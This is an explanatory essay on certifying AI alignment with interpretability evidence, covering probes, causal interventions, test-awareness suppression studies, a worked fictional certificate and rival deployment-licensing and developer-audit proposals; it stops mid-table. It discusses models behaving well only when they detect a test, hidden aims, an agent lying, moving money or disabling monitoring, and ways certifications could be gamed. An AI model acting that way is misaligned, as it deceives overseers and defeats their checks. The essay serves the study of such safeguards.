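# Markets for AI Assurance and Certification Built on Interpretability Evidence

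## What it means to certify an AI model's alignment

AI assurance is the independent checking of claims about an AI system, reported so that people who cannot check the claims themselves can rely on them. Some of these claims concern alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends and no others. A developer might claim, for example, that its model does not deceive users or resist shutdown. Outsiders can test such a claim by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. Some researchers propose that private certification bodies also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. These bodies would record the computations, alter them, observe what changes, and issue certificates for buyers, insurers and governments to rely on.

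The proposal borrows its institutions from product certification, which has settled roles and its own vocabulary. Both are easier to explain using a kitchen appliance than a language model.

### The parties to a certificate

Suppose an American employer buys an electric coffee pot for the staff kitchen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, requires independent approval for many kinds of electrical equipment used at work. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains each party's role in that approval.

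- The standard-setter is a body such as the American National Standards Institute, which publishes the technical requirements. OSHA writes none of these test standards itself.
- The certifier is a private laboratory. It tests the pot against a published standard, allows the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's registered mark, and later inspects actual production.
- OSHA acts as the accreditor. Its staff review the laboratory's competence and its independence from makers and users, generally visit its premises, and audit it regularly afterwards. The laboratory must apply for renewal every five years.
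- The certified firm is the manufacturer, which asks laboratories for a quotation and picks one.
- The people who rely on the certificate are the employer and the staff, who have no way of testing a heating element. OSHA's inspectors rely on it too: they look for the mark and can penalise an employer whose equipment lacks the required approval.

According to OSHA, the mark means only that the laboratory tested the product and that the product complies with one or more safety test standards. OSHA's recognition of the laboratory is not an endorsement of any particular product. OSHA also has no authority over the manufacturer. Its rule binds employers, and manufacturers seek certification because their customers need it.

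The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not issue certifications, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier works to international standards. Accreditation is not compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be reputable.

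An audit is one part of certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. Certification adds a decision on the audit's findings and a formal statement to outsiders.

Assurance is the broadest of these terms, and its meaning varies the most. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces it to accountancy and makes it depend on agreed technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes assurance from auditing. It uses "audit" for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for a more cooperative review that also covers how people built the system.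 The paper acknowledges that other researchers call both audits.

Whether a check counts as independent depends on who controls the checker. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control performs a first-party check, just as the provider's own staff would. Buyers perform second-party checks, and so do regulators acting to protect consumers. Certification must be a third-party check, performed by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

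A manufacturer that vouches for its own product is making a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, write that such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. An AI developer's published safety report on its own model is this kind of declaration, even if an outside laboratory ran some of the tests under the developer's direction.

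### Processes, performance and alignment

A certificate can cover how an organisation runs itself. The certifier checks the firm's policies against a management standard and returns periodically to see whether the firm follows them. AI developers can already obtain such certificates, for instance against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. These certificates are useful, but they cover the firm rather than its models, and a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad model. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns that people often mistake management certificates for product certificates. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and two partners convened this expert group.

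A certificate for a product's measured performance needs a test that others could repeat. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and the method for testing it, but lets the maker choose the material. A certifier could test an AI system's error rate on a fixed set of medical images in the same way.

Alignment is much harder to certify than performance, partly because a certifier needs a stated requirement to check against. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI systems, and for the firms assuring them, as still in development. The Certification Working Group found that early AI governance standards dealt closely with how firms make decisions but gave little direction on what those decisions should achieve. The group wanted governments to settle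 that, since a standards committee has no mandate to choose a society's values. The problem is acute for alignment, because somebody must first decide whose intentions the model should follow and what counts as departing from them.

An AI model may also behave differently in ordinary use than it did in testing. A certifier of coffee pots worries that later pots will differ from the sample tested. Exact copies of an AI model do not differ in that way, but the same model may respond differently to a prompt that was not tested, and no laboratory can try every prompt. The Certification Working Group lists further mismatches with established practice: developers revise their systems gradually, the data around a system shifts, outputs are probabilistic, and firms assemble products from opaque components made by other firms.

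The most serious difficulty in certifying alignment is that a sufficiently capable model might detect from its input that it is being tested. If it had aims its developer did not intend, it could then behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Good test results alone would not distinguish it from a model with the intended aims. A coffee pot, by contrast, heats water the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a safety standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element would fail in its purpose. Those who want certifiers to examine a model's internals fear that behavioural tests leave a similar gap.

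### The tools for looking inside

The idea of using interpretability to certify AI models is several years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers and funders support interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing.

A model processes an input by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same in use. Recording activations requires white-box access, which is access to the weights and activations as well as to inputs and outputs.

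A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations while the model processes true and false statements, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, that shows the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers use a probe to test for a concept they have already chosen. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts they had not thought to test for. This is a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of many learned features, few of which are active at once. Researchers study the inputs that activate a feature and propose a meaning for it, but that meaning is still their interpretation.

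In a causal intervention, a researcher replaces, removes or adds to part of a model's activations while it runs, then compares the output with that of an unaltered run. If suppressing a feature changes the answer, something in the altered activations helped produce it. A probe or a sparse autoencoder alone cannot establish this.

### Three strengths of alignment claim

A certifier does not have to pass judgement on a model as a whole. ISO/IEC include a claim among the things that a body can assess, and Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement on whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear. The exact wording of an alignment claim therefore decides how much work the certifier has to do. A developer worried about dishonest models might put forward any of these:

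1. In 10,000 test conversations, under stated conditions, the model never gave a false account of its own actions.
2. The model has an internal signal that registers when it is under test, and removing that signal does not make its accounts of its actions any less truthful.
3. The model has no hidden aims.

Behavioural evidence is enough for the claim about test conversations. The certifier needs the transcripts, the settings, the scoring rule and some assurance that the developer did not pick the favourable runs, and a second laboratory with the same model can repeat the exercise. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is verification, which means confirming a claim about past events or results already obtained. Buyers, though, care about how the model will behave when they use it. A claim about intended future use can only be validated, a weaker standard which confirms that the claim is plausible.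 Using test results to support such a claim requires a separate argument that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently in response to the remaining differences.

The claim about a test-detecting signal is about a mechanism inside the model, so the certifier needs white-box access. The evidence required depends on what the developer says about the mechanism. To show that the signal is present, the certifier could find it with a probe and then intervene on it to confirm that it affects something. To show that it has no effect on honesty, the certifier would remove it across a stated range of inputs and compare the model's accounts with and without it. That comparison is weak evidence unless the removal worked, and a network may carry the same information in more than one place. A claim that the signal is absent is harder to support, because failing to find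 it is evidence of absence only if the method usually finds such signals when they exist. The certifier would need to know the method's detection rate, perhaps from trials on models in which other researchers had planted such a signal.

Another weakness of claims about mechanisms is that someone still has to show that the mechanisms matter for what the model does. Carnahan and Phelps contrast the performance standard for water pipe with a design standard, which requires copper of a given gauge but sets no pressure requirement. A finding about a model's internals resembles the design standard because it describes what the model contains. A model could lack one dangerous mechanism and still do the same harm through another.

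The claim that a model has "no hidden aims" is harder to certify, because a single hidden aim would refute it but no finite number of tests or searches can prove it. Strong support could come from a nearly complete account of what the network computes, which none of the tools above provides by itself. Without one, a certifier could combine behavioural tests with searches of the model's internals whose miss rate has been measured on deliberately planted aims, and argue that any real hidden aim would be no harder to find than those. That argument is the weakest step, because testers can plant only the kinds of aims they have thought of. The result would be a degree of confidence, whereas certificates usually state that a product meets a requirement. The Certification Working Group notes that uncertain, probabilistic results fit badly with that form.

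A certificate for either of the narrower claims could therefore be accurate and still mislead a buyer who took it to mean that the model has no hidden aims. The confusion between management certificates and product certificates suggests how easily this could happen. An alignment certificate would have to state its claim in full and list the tests, inputs and model version the certifier used.

### Whether anyone has issued such a certificate

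As of 7 October 2026, there is no confirmed example to cite of an alignment certificate based on interpretability evidence, and no dedicated search showing that none exists. Official documents from the preceding years treat even ordinary certification of AI products as a future possibility. *Market Development* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, discusses what certification of AI systems could do for the market, with the ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances as one model. It identifies gaining legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge. In September 2025 the UK government left the certification of AI products out of its plans for the assurance market, which it described as a complement to a product regime "should a regime emerge". It also found that none of the existing certifications for competence in AI assurance came from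 an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Neither government was looking specifically for alignment certificates, so the fact that they mention none is weak evidence that none existed.

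## The case for certificates based on a model's internals

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test can produce the same transcripts as a model with the intended aims. A certifier who can alter the models' internal computations can tell them apart by suppressing whatever represents being tested and running the scenario again. Only the model with the intended aims should still behave well.

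*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) bases a proposal for private certification on this reasoning. It notes that the main alignment methods work on outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. These methods don't examine the process that produced the answers, so good behaviour can have bad causes. Certifiers, insurers and buyers who rely on the behaviour therefore cannot know whether it will persist when circumstances change. The paper calls for giving them causal evidence from interventions on the model's internals.

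Current models give the worry some basis. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found low rates of deception. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that these were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", meaning the model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers had the access to investigate further. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how they found internal features that became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Some of its good conduct therefore seemed to depend on recognising the test, but even with the features suppressed it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so the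 experiment had not revealed a model with hidden aims.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that changing a model's internal test awareness can change how readily it complies with harmful requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing such awareness in that later model led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. What a model writes about its situation is an unreliable substitute for such experiments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and warns that output monitoring will miss awareness that a model acts on but doesn't mention.

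### What the proposal asks of each party

Sengupta and colleagues propose that certifiers run standardised intervention tests that other laboratories could repeat. Certifiers would rerun the tests on new versions of a model to confirm that its circuits, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, still behave as before. In one of the paper's examples, auditors check that a model's bias-detection circuits activate appropriately across demographic groups, and offer this as evidence of compliance with anti-discrimination rules. The example falls short of the paper's own standard because activation shows only that a circuit responds to something. The auditors would still have to alter the circuit to learn whether it affects any decision.

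Insurers would assess how robust a model's safety-critical circuits are and whether it contains known patterns of deception. They would also measure polysemanticity, where single neurons take part in several unrelated features, in the layers that make decisions. The paper gives no method for turning these measurements into an expected loss, which an insurer needs to set a premium. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) does model a premium discount for verifiable interpretability, but there the term refers to explanations that help a human overseer catch an error before it causes a claim. Findings about circuits might also reduce losses, but someone would have to show how they do so.

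Buyers' contracts would require a vendor whose model makes high-stakes decisions to show that it can trace each decision to the circuits that produced it.

Designers face the longest list of demands. The authors want models with these properties:

- Modularity, so that examiners can inspect components separately.
- Sparsity and a limit on the number of features per unit, both to reduce polysemanticity.
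- Audit hooks, which are points in the system that write records of its internal states to a log nobody can alter afterwards.
- Provenance records, which track where an internal representation came from.
- Parts that engineers can edit individually without disturbing the rest.

Developers would have to impose these constraints when designing and training a model, because the authors do not think developers can add them afterwards. The authors do not measure how the constraints would affect capability. In one passage they accept a trade-off with a model's raw capacity, and in another they suggest that transparent designs might sacrifice no capability. They also note that current architectures are designed primarily for performance and so end up with entangled representations. For some time, certifiers would therefore have to examine models that were not designed to be examined. The authors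 suggest starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models.

The paper reports no experiments. Seth's website lists it as a position paper and a spotlight talk at a 2025 EurIPS workshop. It carries the name of Lexsi Labs, a company that describes its work as combining interpretability, alignment and governance. The company would presumably gain if buyers began to demand this kind of evidence, so independent support should count for more.

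The paper acknowledges that its methods need scarce experts and a lot of computing, and that interventions on activations do not yet scale to the largest models. It also warns of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model's workings that fail under scrutiny and could give an audit false authority.

The advantage of evidence from a model's internals over behavioural tests is that it can distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. Reproducibility does not make it uniquely suited to independent verification, because a second laboratory can rerun a behavioural test far more easily than a circuit analysis, and with less access to the model.

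### When an account of a network is faithful

To keep explanation theater out of a certificate, a certifier needs a way to test whether an account of a network is true. Sengupta and colleagues take their test from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out in general form.

The theory treats both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models. The network has a vast number of variables, one for each activation, and the explanation has only a few. An alignment assigns each variable in the explanation to a group of activations and translates their values into the variable's value. The explanation is faithful if changing one of its variables gives the same output as making the matching change to the network's activations.

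Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about shapes. The input consists of two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. A network that always answers correctly might work this way or might use some quite different method. Its answers alone do not settle the matter, but a swap can:

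1. Take as the base input *triangle, triangle* and *triangle, square*. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Take as the source input *square, triangle* and *triangle, triangle*. Its first pair does not match.
3. In the algorithm, keep the base input but replace its result for the first pair with the source's result. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true".
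4. Run the network on the source input and copy the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair. Paste them into the network's run on the base input.
5. Compare the outputs. If the network also switches to "true", the two interventions match.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

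accuracy = (input pairs with matching outputs after the swap) ÷ (input pairs tested)

If the base and source inputs are identical, the swap changes nothing and the score is the ordinary rate of agreement between the two models' answers. Swaps between different inputs provide the new information. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the simple model exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how closely the simple model approximates it.

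The puzzle has three possible shapes in each of four positions, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm and used code to verify that every intervention matched. A language model has too many inputs to enumerate, so an examiner has to sample them, and the result depends on the sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate.

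*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. One experiment compared a network that reads handwritten digits with simplified versions of itself, each missing half of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, its agreement fell to 68.9%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that reported "99% faithful" without stating the swapping rule.

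Trained networks are harder to examine than the hand-built one, in which Geiger and colleagues knew which neurons held which result. Training tends to spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other variables, so researchers have to search for a transformation of the activations that separates them. A flexible search may find one even if the network doesn't use those variables, and researchers disagree about whether two examiners would arrive at the same account.

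Interchange intervention accuracy is also a poor standard for certifying claims about rare misconduct. If a model misbehaved in 18 out of 1,000 runs after a swap, it would still agree 98.2% of the time with a simple model that never misbehaves, which would look like an excellent score. A certifier should instead compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the intervention.

### From an experiment to a certificate

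Sengupta and colleagues call for standardised intervention tests but do not specify one. A certifier could build one from causal abstraction and the reporting rules in Asiaee. Asiaee calls a score "certified" if it carries a statistical guarantee, and no outside body is involved. His rules are still useful to a certification body because they limit an examiner's freedom to find what the client hopes for. The procedure would have seven steps.

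1. State the claim. It should name the model version, the mechanism, the behaviour and the size of effect that would refute it. "The model does not behave well merely because it is under test" is too vague to check.

2. Fix the hypothesis, data, method and pass mark in advance. Asiaee asks evaluators to declare the population of inputs, the population of interventions and the score. The plan should also fix the number of runs. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid if the examiner keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. Asiaee's alternative, a confidence sequence, remains valid however often the examiner looks, usually at the price of a wider interval.

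3. Locate the mechanism, using data that will play no part in the final test. Sengupta and colleagues cite a benchmark called MIB, on which methods that score each component's contribution often located circuits better than sparse-autoencoder features did. An examiner who tries many candidates and reports the best will tend to overstate the result. The simplest correction in Asiaee's paper divides the permitted error among the candidates, so that with 20 of them a 5% error rate becomes 0.25% each.

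4. Intervene on the mechanism, and check that the intervention worked. For test awareness, researchers often use activation steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed how often models said they were being tested, but by amounts that depended on the model, and that strong steering could degrade performance generally. An examiner therefore has to steer hard enough to suppress the signal without damaging the model.

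5. Compare the result with controls. Suppressing a random direction of the same size shows how much of the change comes from mere disturbance. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network shows whether the search finds "mechanisms" where training has put none.

6. Have a second team repeat the work. Rerunning the original code would catch only clerical errors. The second team should locate the mechanism for itself, from the written claim and the same model.

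7. Issue a certificate limited to that claim and that model version. It should include the interval, the controls and any failed attempts.

The controls matter more than they may seem to. In the digit-reading experiment, Asiaee also removed half of the units at random, which no one would propose as an explanation of the network. With the 10% swapping rule, the randomly reduced network agreed with the original 95.4% of the time and cleared a 90% threshold after 249 runs, so a certifier with a 90% pass mark and no random control would have certified it.

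However, random directions are not always a strong enough comparison. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming made it more aware of being evaluated, but steering with features related to sycophancy had a similar effect. An examiner who had tried only the scheming features might have reported a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness. The certifier's plan should therefore include directions that represent plausible rival explanations.

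A certifier can also try the whole method on a model already known to behave differently in tests and in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. When they used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, it behaved during tests as it would in deployment. They had derived the steering direction from the model before this extra training, so the direction did not simply encode the habit they had planted. The trial shows that suppression can reveal a difference between test and deployment behaviour when one exists. It covered one model with one harmless habit, and the evidence on how often internal methods find worse behaviour is separate.

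Running the interventions may be a small part of the work of certification. Asiaee also tested explanations of how GPT-2 Small, an old language model with about 124 million parameters, predicts who receives the drink in a sentence where John gives one to Mary. He measured how much of the model's normal behaviour returns when an examiner copies selected activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted sentence. Copying the activations of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words, restored about 97% of that behaviour. Certifying that the true figure was at least 90% took only 102 runs.

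Copying three heads restored about 96%, and that explanation passed the same mark after 110 runs. The statistics confirm that both sets of heads matter, but a certifier cannot use them to determine which set correctly describes the mechanism. Asiaee says that his method reliably estimates a score but does not establish that the explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

### A fictional certificate on test awareness

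In a fictional case, a developer sells an AI agent that handles companies' email and payments. The developer claims that suppressing the internal representation of being tested in one version of the underlying model raises that version's rate of misconduct by less than 2 percentage points.

Before any runs, the certifier fixes a definition of misconduct that covers lying to the user, moving money without permission and disabling monitoring. The plan is to run 1,000 scenarios in each condition, with and without suppression. The claim passes only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the rise in misconduct is below 2 points. If the rule used only the measured rise, a small, noisy study could pass by luck.

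The certifier locates the representation using a separate set of transcripts. Suppressing it brings the model's ability to tell tests from ordinary work down to about chance, and suppressing random directions of the same size makes little difference to its conduct. The search finds nothing comparable in an untrained copy. The main experiment gives these results:

| Condition | Scenarios | Cases of misconduct | Rate |
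|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Test representation suppressed | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |

The measured rise is 0.8 points, with a standard error of √[(0.010 × 0.990 ÷ 1,000) + (0.018 × 0.982 ÷ 1,000)], or about 0.53 points. The 95% interval is the measured rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about −0.2 to 1.8 points. Its upper end is below 2 points, so the claim passes. A second team independently locates the representation and reaches the same verdict, and the certifier issues the certificate.

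The model passed narrowly. If it had misbehaved 20 times under suppression instead of 18, the interval would have reached about 2.1 points and the claim would have failed. A model whose true rise was exactly 2 points should fail, but it would pass a few times in every hundred attempts, so a developer who could keep trying new certifiers and publish only the success would eventually get a certificate.

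The calculation uses an approximation suited to large samples whose size is fixed in advance. The most cautious interval in Asiaee's paper requires no assumption about how much the results vary, but with it a certifier would need about 18,400 scenarios to measure just one of the two misconduct rates to within a percentage point. Methods that adapt to the observed variation reduced the number of samples needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. Using the same scenarios in both conditions would often reduce the number too, because it removes differences between scenarios from the comparison.

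This certificate does not establish that suppression has no effect, though a buyer could easily read it that way. The interval includes zero, but the best single estimate is that misconduct nearly doubled. If real work resembled the scenarios, a rise of 0.8 percentage points would mean 8,000 more cases of misconduct per million tasks, and the interval allows for as many as 18,000. The experiment cannot show whether 2 points is an acceptable limit, because that is a judgement about harm.

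The certificate also does not show that the model behaves well. It covers only the difference that suppression makes, and the unaltered model already misbehaved in 1% of scenarios. A model that misbehaved in half of the scenarios, with and without suppression, could also pass if it were tested on enough of them.

The certifier may not have really removed the model's recognition of the test, and this doubt is harder to resolve. In the fictional case, the model could no longer tell tests from ordinary work when asked, but another copy of the information might still have influenced its behavior. A claim that a mechanism has little effect is easier to pass when the intervention is weaker, so developers would have a strong incentive to prefer certifiers with weaker tools. The pass rule should therefore require proof that the suppression worked, and the certifier should have shown beforehand that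 its method exposes a planted difference, as Hua and colleagues did.

A published result that resembles such a pass shows how hard one can be to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model, barely changed its score for self-preservation bias. Steering in the opposite direction, to increase awareness, lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so the direction was clearly connected to the behaviour. But the unaltered model had used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8% of its responses. Suppression may have had little effect because awareness was not hiding any bias, or because there was hardly any awareness to suppress. Steering was not possible at all for two other models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1.

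Finally, the fictional certificate covers only one cause of misleading good behaviour. The agent might behave well on small payments and steal only when the sum is large. Its good record would then not depend on recognising tests, so suppressing that recognition would not change its behaviour. The certifier would need a different claim, about how the model uses the size of a payment, and scenarios with sums large enough to trigger theft.

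## The case for certifying deployments and developers instead

A certificate about one mechanism in one version of a model leaves out much of what determines whether anyone is harmed, including the hospital or bank that uses the model and the developer's other models. Two rival proposals aim to address these omissions. One would license particular uses of a model, and the other would audit the whole company that built it. Both allow for interpretability evidence, but neither makes it the deciding test.

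### Licensing a use

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that examining a model's internals can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, but argues that such evidence should not be the deciding condition for deployment. A hospital can know how a triage system works without knowing who will monitor it, who is responsible for its mistakes or who can switch it off.

Konrad and colleagues argue that a model's ability on one task is a poor guide to its ability on a similar one. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex managerial problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues therefore want permission to be granted for a specific use, with a named "deployer of record" responsible for it. The same model might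 be acceptable for low-stakes drafting but prohibited for autonomous diagnosis.

Their other argument is an analogy with surgeons. Institutions let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition. They rely on her training, examinations and supervised practice, and limit her to a defined role. Afterwards they monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can withdraw her licence. Board exams may test her knowledge of the mechanisms of disease, but not of the neural processes behind her judgement. Requiring an understanding of an AI system's mechanism before anyone may use it is therefore a different standard from the usual one, not a stricter version of it.

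The analogy to surgical licensing works better for competence than for alignment. A licensing body can assume a lot about a surgeon's motives because she is human and has a career to lose. The threat of a lawsuit influences her directly, but it influences only the people who deploy an AI system, not the system itself. She also operates on one patient at a time, while every copy of a model shares the same flaws. Konrad and colleagues say they are comparing institutions and not minds, which is fair. But the institutions that license surgeons depend on background knowledge of people, and nobody has comparable knowledge of models.

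### Six conditions, and the weakest decides

The paper turns the argument into a reporting standard called Verification Coverage, which has six conditions:

| Condition | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised domain? | Share of logged queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, even as the model approaches the checker's own ability? | A check for each output; evaluators' accuracy at different capability gaps |
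| Monitoring maturity | Will anyone detect failures and drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named actor responsible? | An identifiable party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Are there fixed triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system? | Thresholds, a named decision-maker, and the time taken to act |

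Each condition scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest score:

VCmin = min(v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6)

A zero on any required condition blocks the deployment. Assessors may publish a weighted average, but only beside the six separate scores. If a deployment passes, the responsible institution may consider it but does not have to approve it.

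Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. Examiners have identified the circuits the model uses to recognise emergencies, a second team has confirmed the finding, and the model does very well in trials. The hospital has defined the scope, named a responsible doctor, set up an appeals process and written down when it would withdraw the system, but it has no plan to check the system's performance in use. The scores are (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Their average is 0.83, but VCmin is 0, so the hospital is not permitted to proceed.

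The strictness makes sense in this case. If the hospital began to serve a different population, the model might miss emergencies that the new patients describe in unfamiliar ways, even though the examiners' account of its circuits could still be accurate. Nobody would notice the missed cases, so the withdrawal triggers would never fire. More internal evidence would not help, because it could only support verifier strength, which already scores 1.

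If applied generally, Konrad and colleagues' rule would apparently stop most AI medical devices already approved in the United States. They cite a review that found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in the documents of only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9.0%), and they say a gap of this kind would directly block authorisation. They also rate five existing regimes, including medicine, credit and criminal justice, and give each a low mark on at least one condition, though they describe these ratings as illustrative.

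The yes-or-no scores also hide a judgement about what counts as "sufficiently documented". A deployer could satisfy several conditions largely through paperwork, since naming a responsible doctor does not ensure that she acts. The paper does not test whether deployments that pass cause less harm than those that fail.

### What the 53-point gap measures

Konrad and colleagues cite a 53-percentage-point gap to show that understanding a model does not give anyone control over it. Their abstract describes the gap as one between internal representations and "output correction", but the original study measured something else. That study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested two small language models on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A physician wrote half the cases, and the rest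 were real messages from Medicaid patients with identifying details removed.

One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers trained a probe on its activations to separate hazardous cases from benign ones. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random benign one, was 98.2%. The 53.1-point gap is a ranking score minus a detection rate, and neither number measures how many errors anyone corrected.

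The gap also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9% and the gap shrank to about 25 points.

The probe's score may also be inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages, so a classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 83%. A probe on the first of the model's 28 layers already scored about 96%, before most of the model's processing. What the paper calls the model's knowledge may partly be just the wording of the message.

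The correction results are separate, and they support Konrad and colleagues better than the 53-point figure does. Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention:

- In the other model, Steerling-8B, they altered concepts associated with hazards. This fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 that the model had caught, which was no better than altering random concepts.
- In Qwen, they set 20 hazard-related sparse-autoencoder features to the levels typical of successful detections. No output changed.
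- They pushed Qwen's activations at one layer towards those of cases it had caught. At the highest strength this fixed 16 of 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of 65 correct detections.
- The best method used a similar direction at another layer and a higher strength. It fixed 19 of 79, or 24%, and lost 4 of 65.

The sparse autoencoder was a weak example of its kind. The researchers trained it only on the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token. All four methods also intervened while the model was running, and the researchers note that retraining might work better.

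Only part of this applies to alignment claims. The models were making mistakes, not concealing anything, and physicians could supply the right answers. Nobody has comparable answers for checking whether a model has hidden aims. A certifier also does not need to repair a model, because it can refuse to certify it. The study is more direct evidence against another promise that Sengupta and colleagues make, that engineers could edit circuits to reduce bias or toxicity without redeploying the model.

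Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect, perhaps because later layers compensated. A certification examiner who saw the same result for test awareness, without proof that the intervention had worked, might wrongly conclude that the model's behavior did not depend on test awareness.

Basu and colleagues also suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that flags doubtful cases for human review. Such a probe could provide part of the monitoring that the hospital in the example lacks, even if nobody could use the probe's information to correct the model.

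### Auditing the whole developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor.

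The paper mainly warns against what it calls an abstraction error, where an auditor reaches a correct finding about one part of a company and people take it as a finding about the whole. The fictional certificate for an email-and-payments agent could mislead in four such ways. The developer might run an unexamined internal version with wider permissions. Engineers might later loosen a filter or give the agent a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them when software chains many of its actions together. Or a thief might copy the weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without safeguards. Auditors should therefore examine the company's computing hardware and its decision-making as well as its models.

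Since no audit can examine everything, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's result. They call their cost estimates "loose".

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
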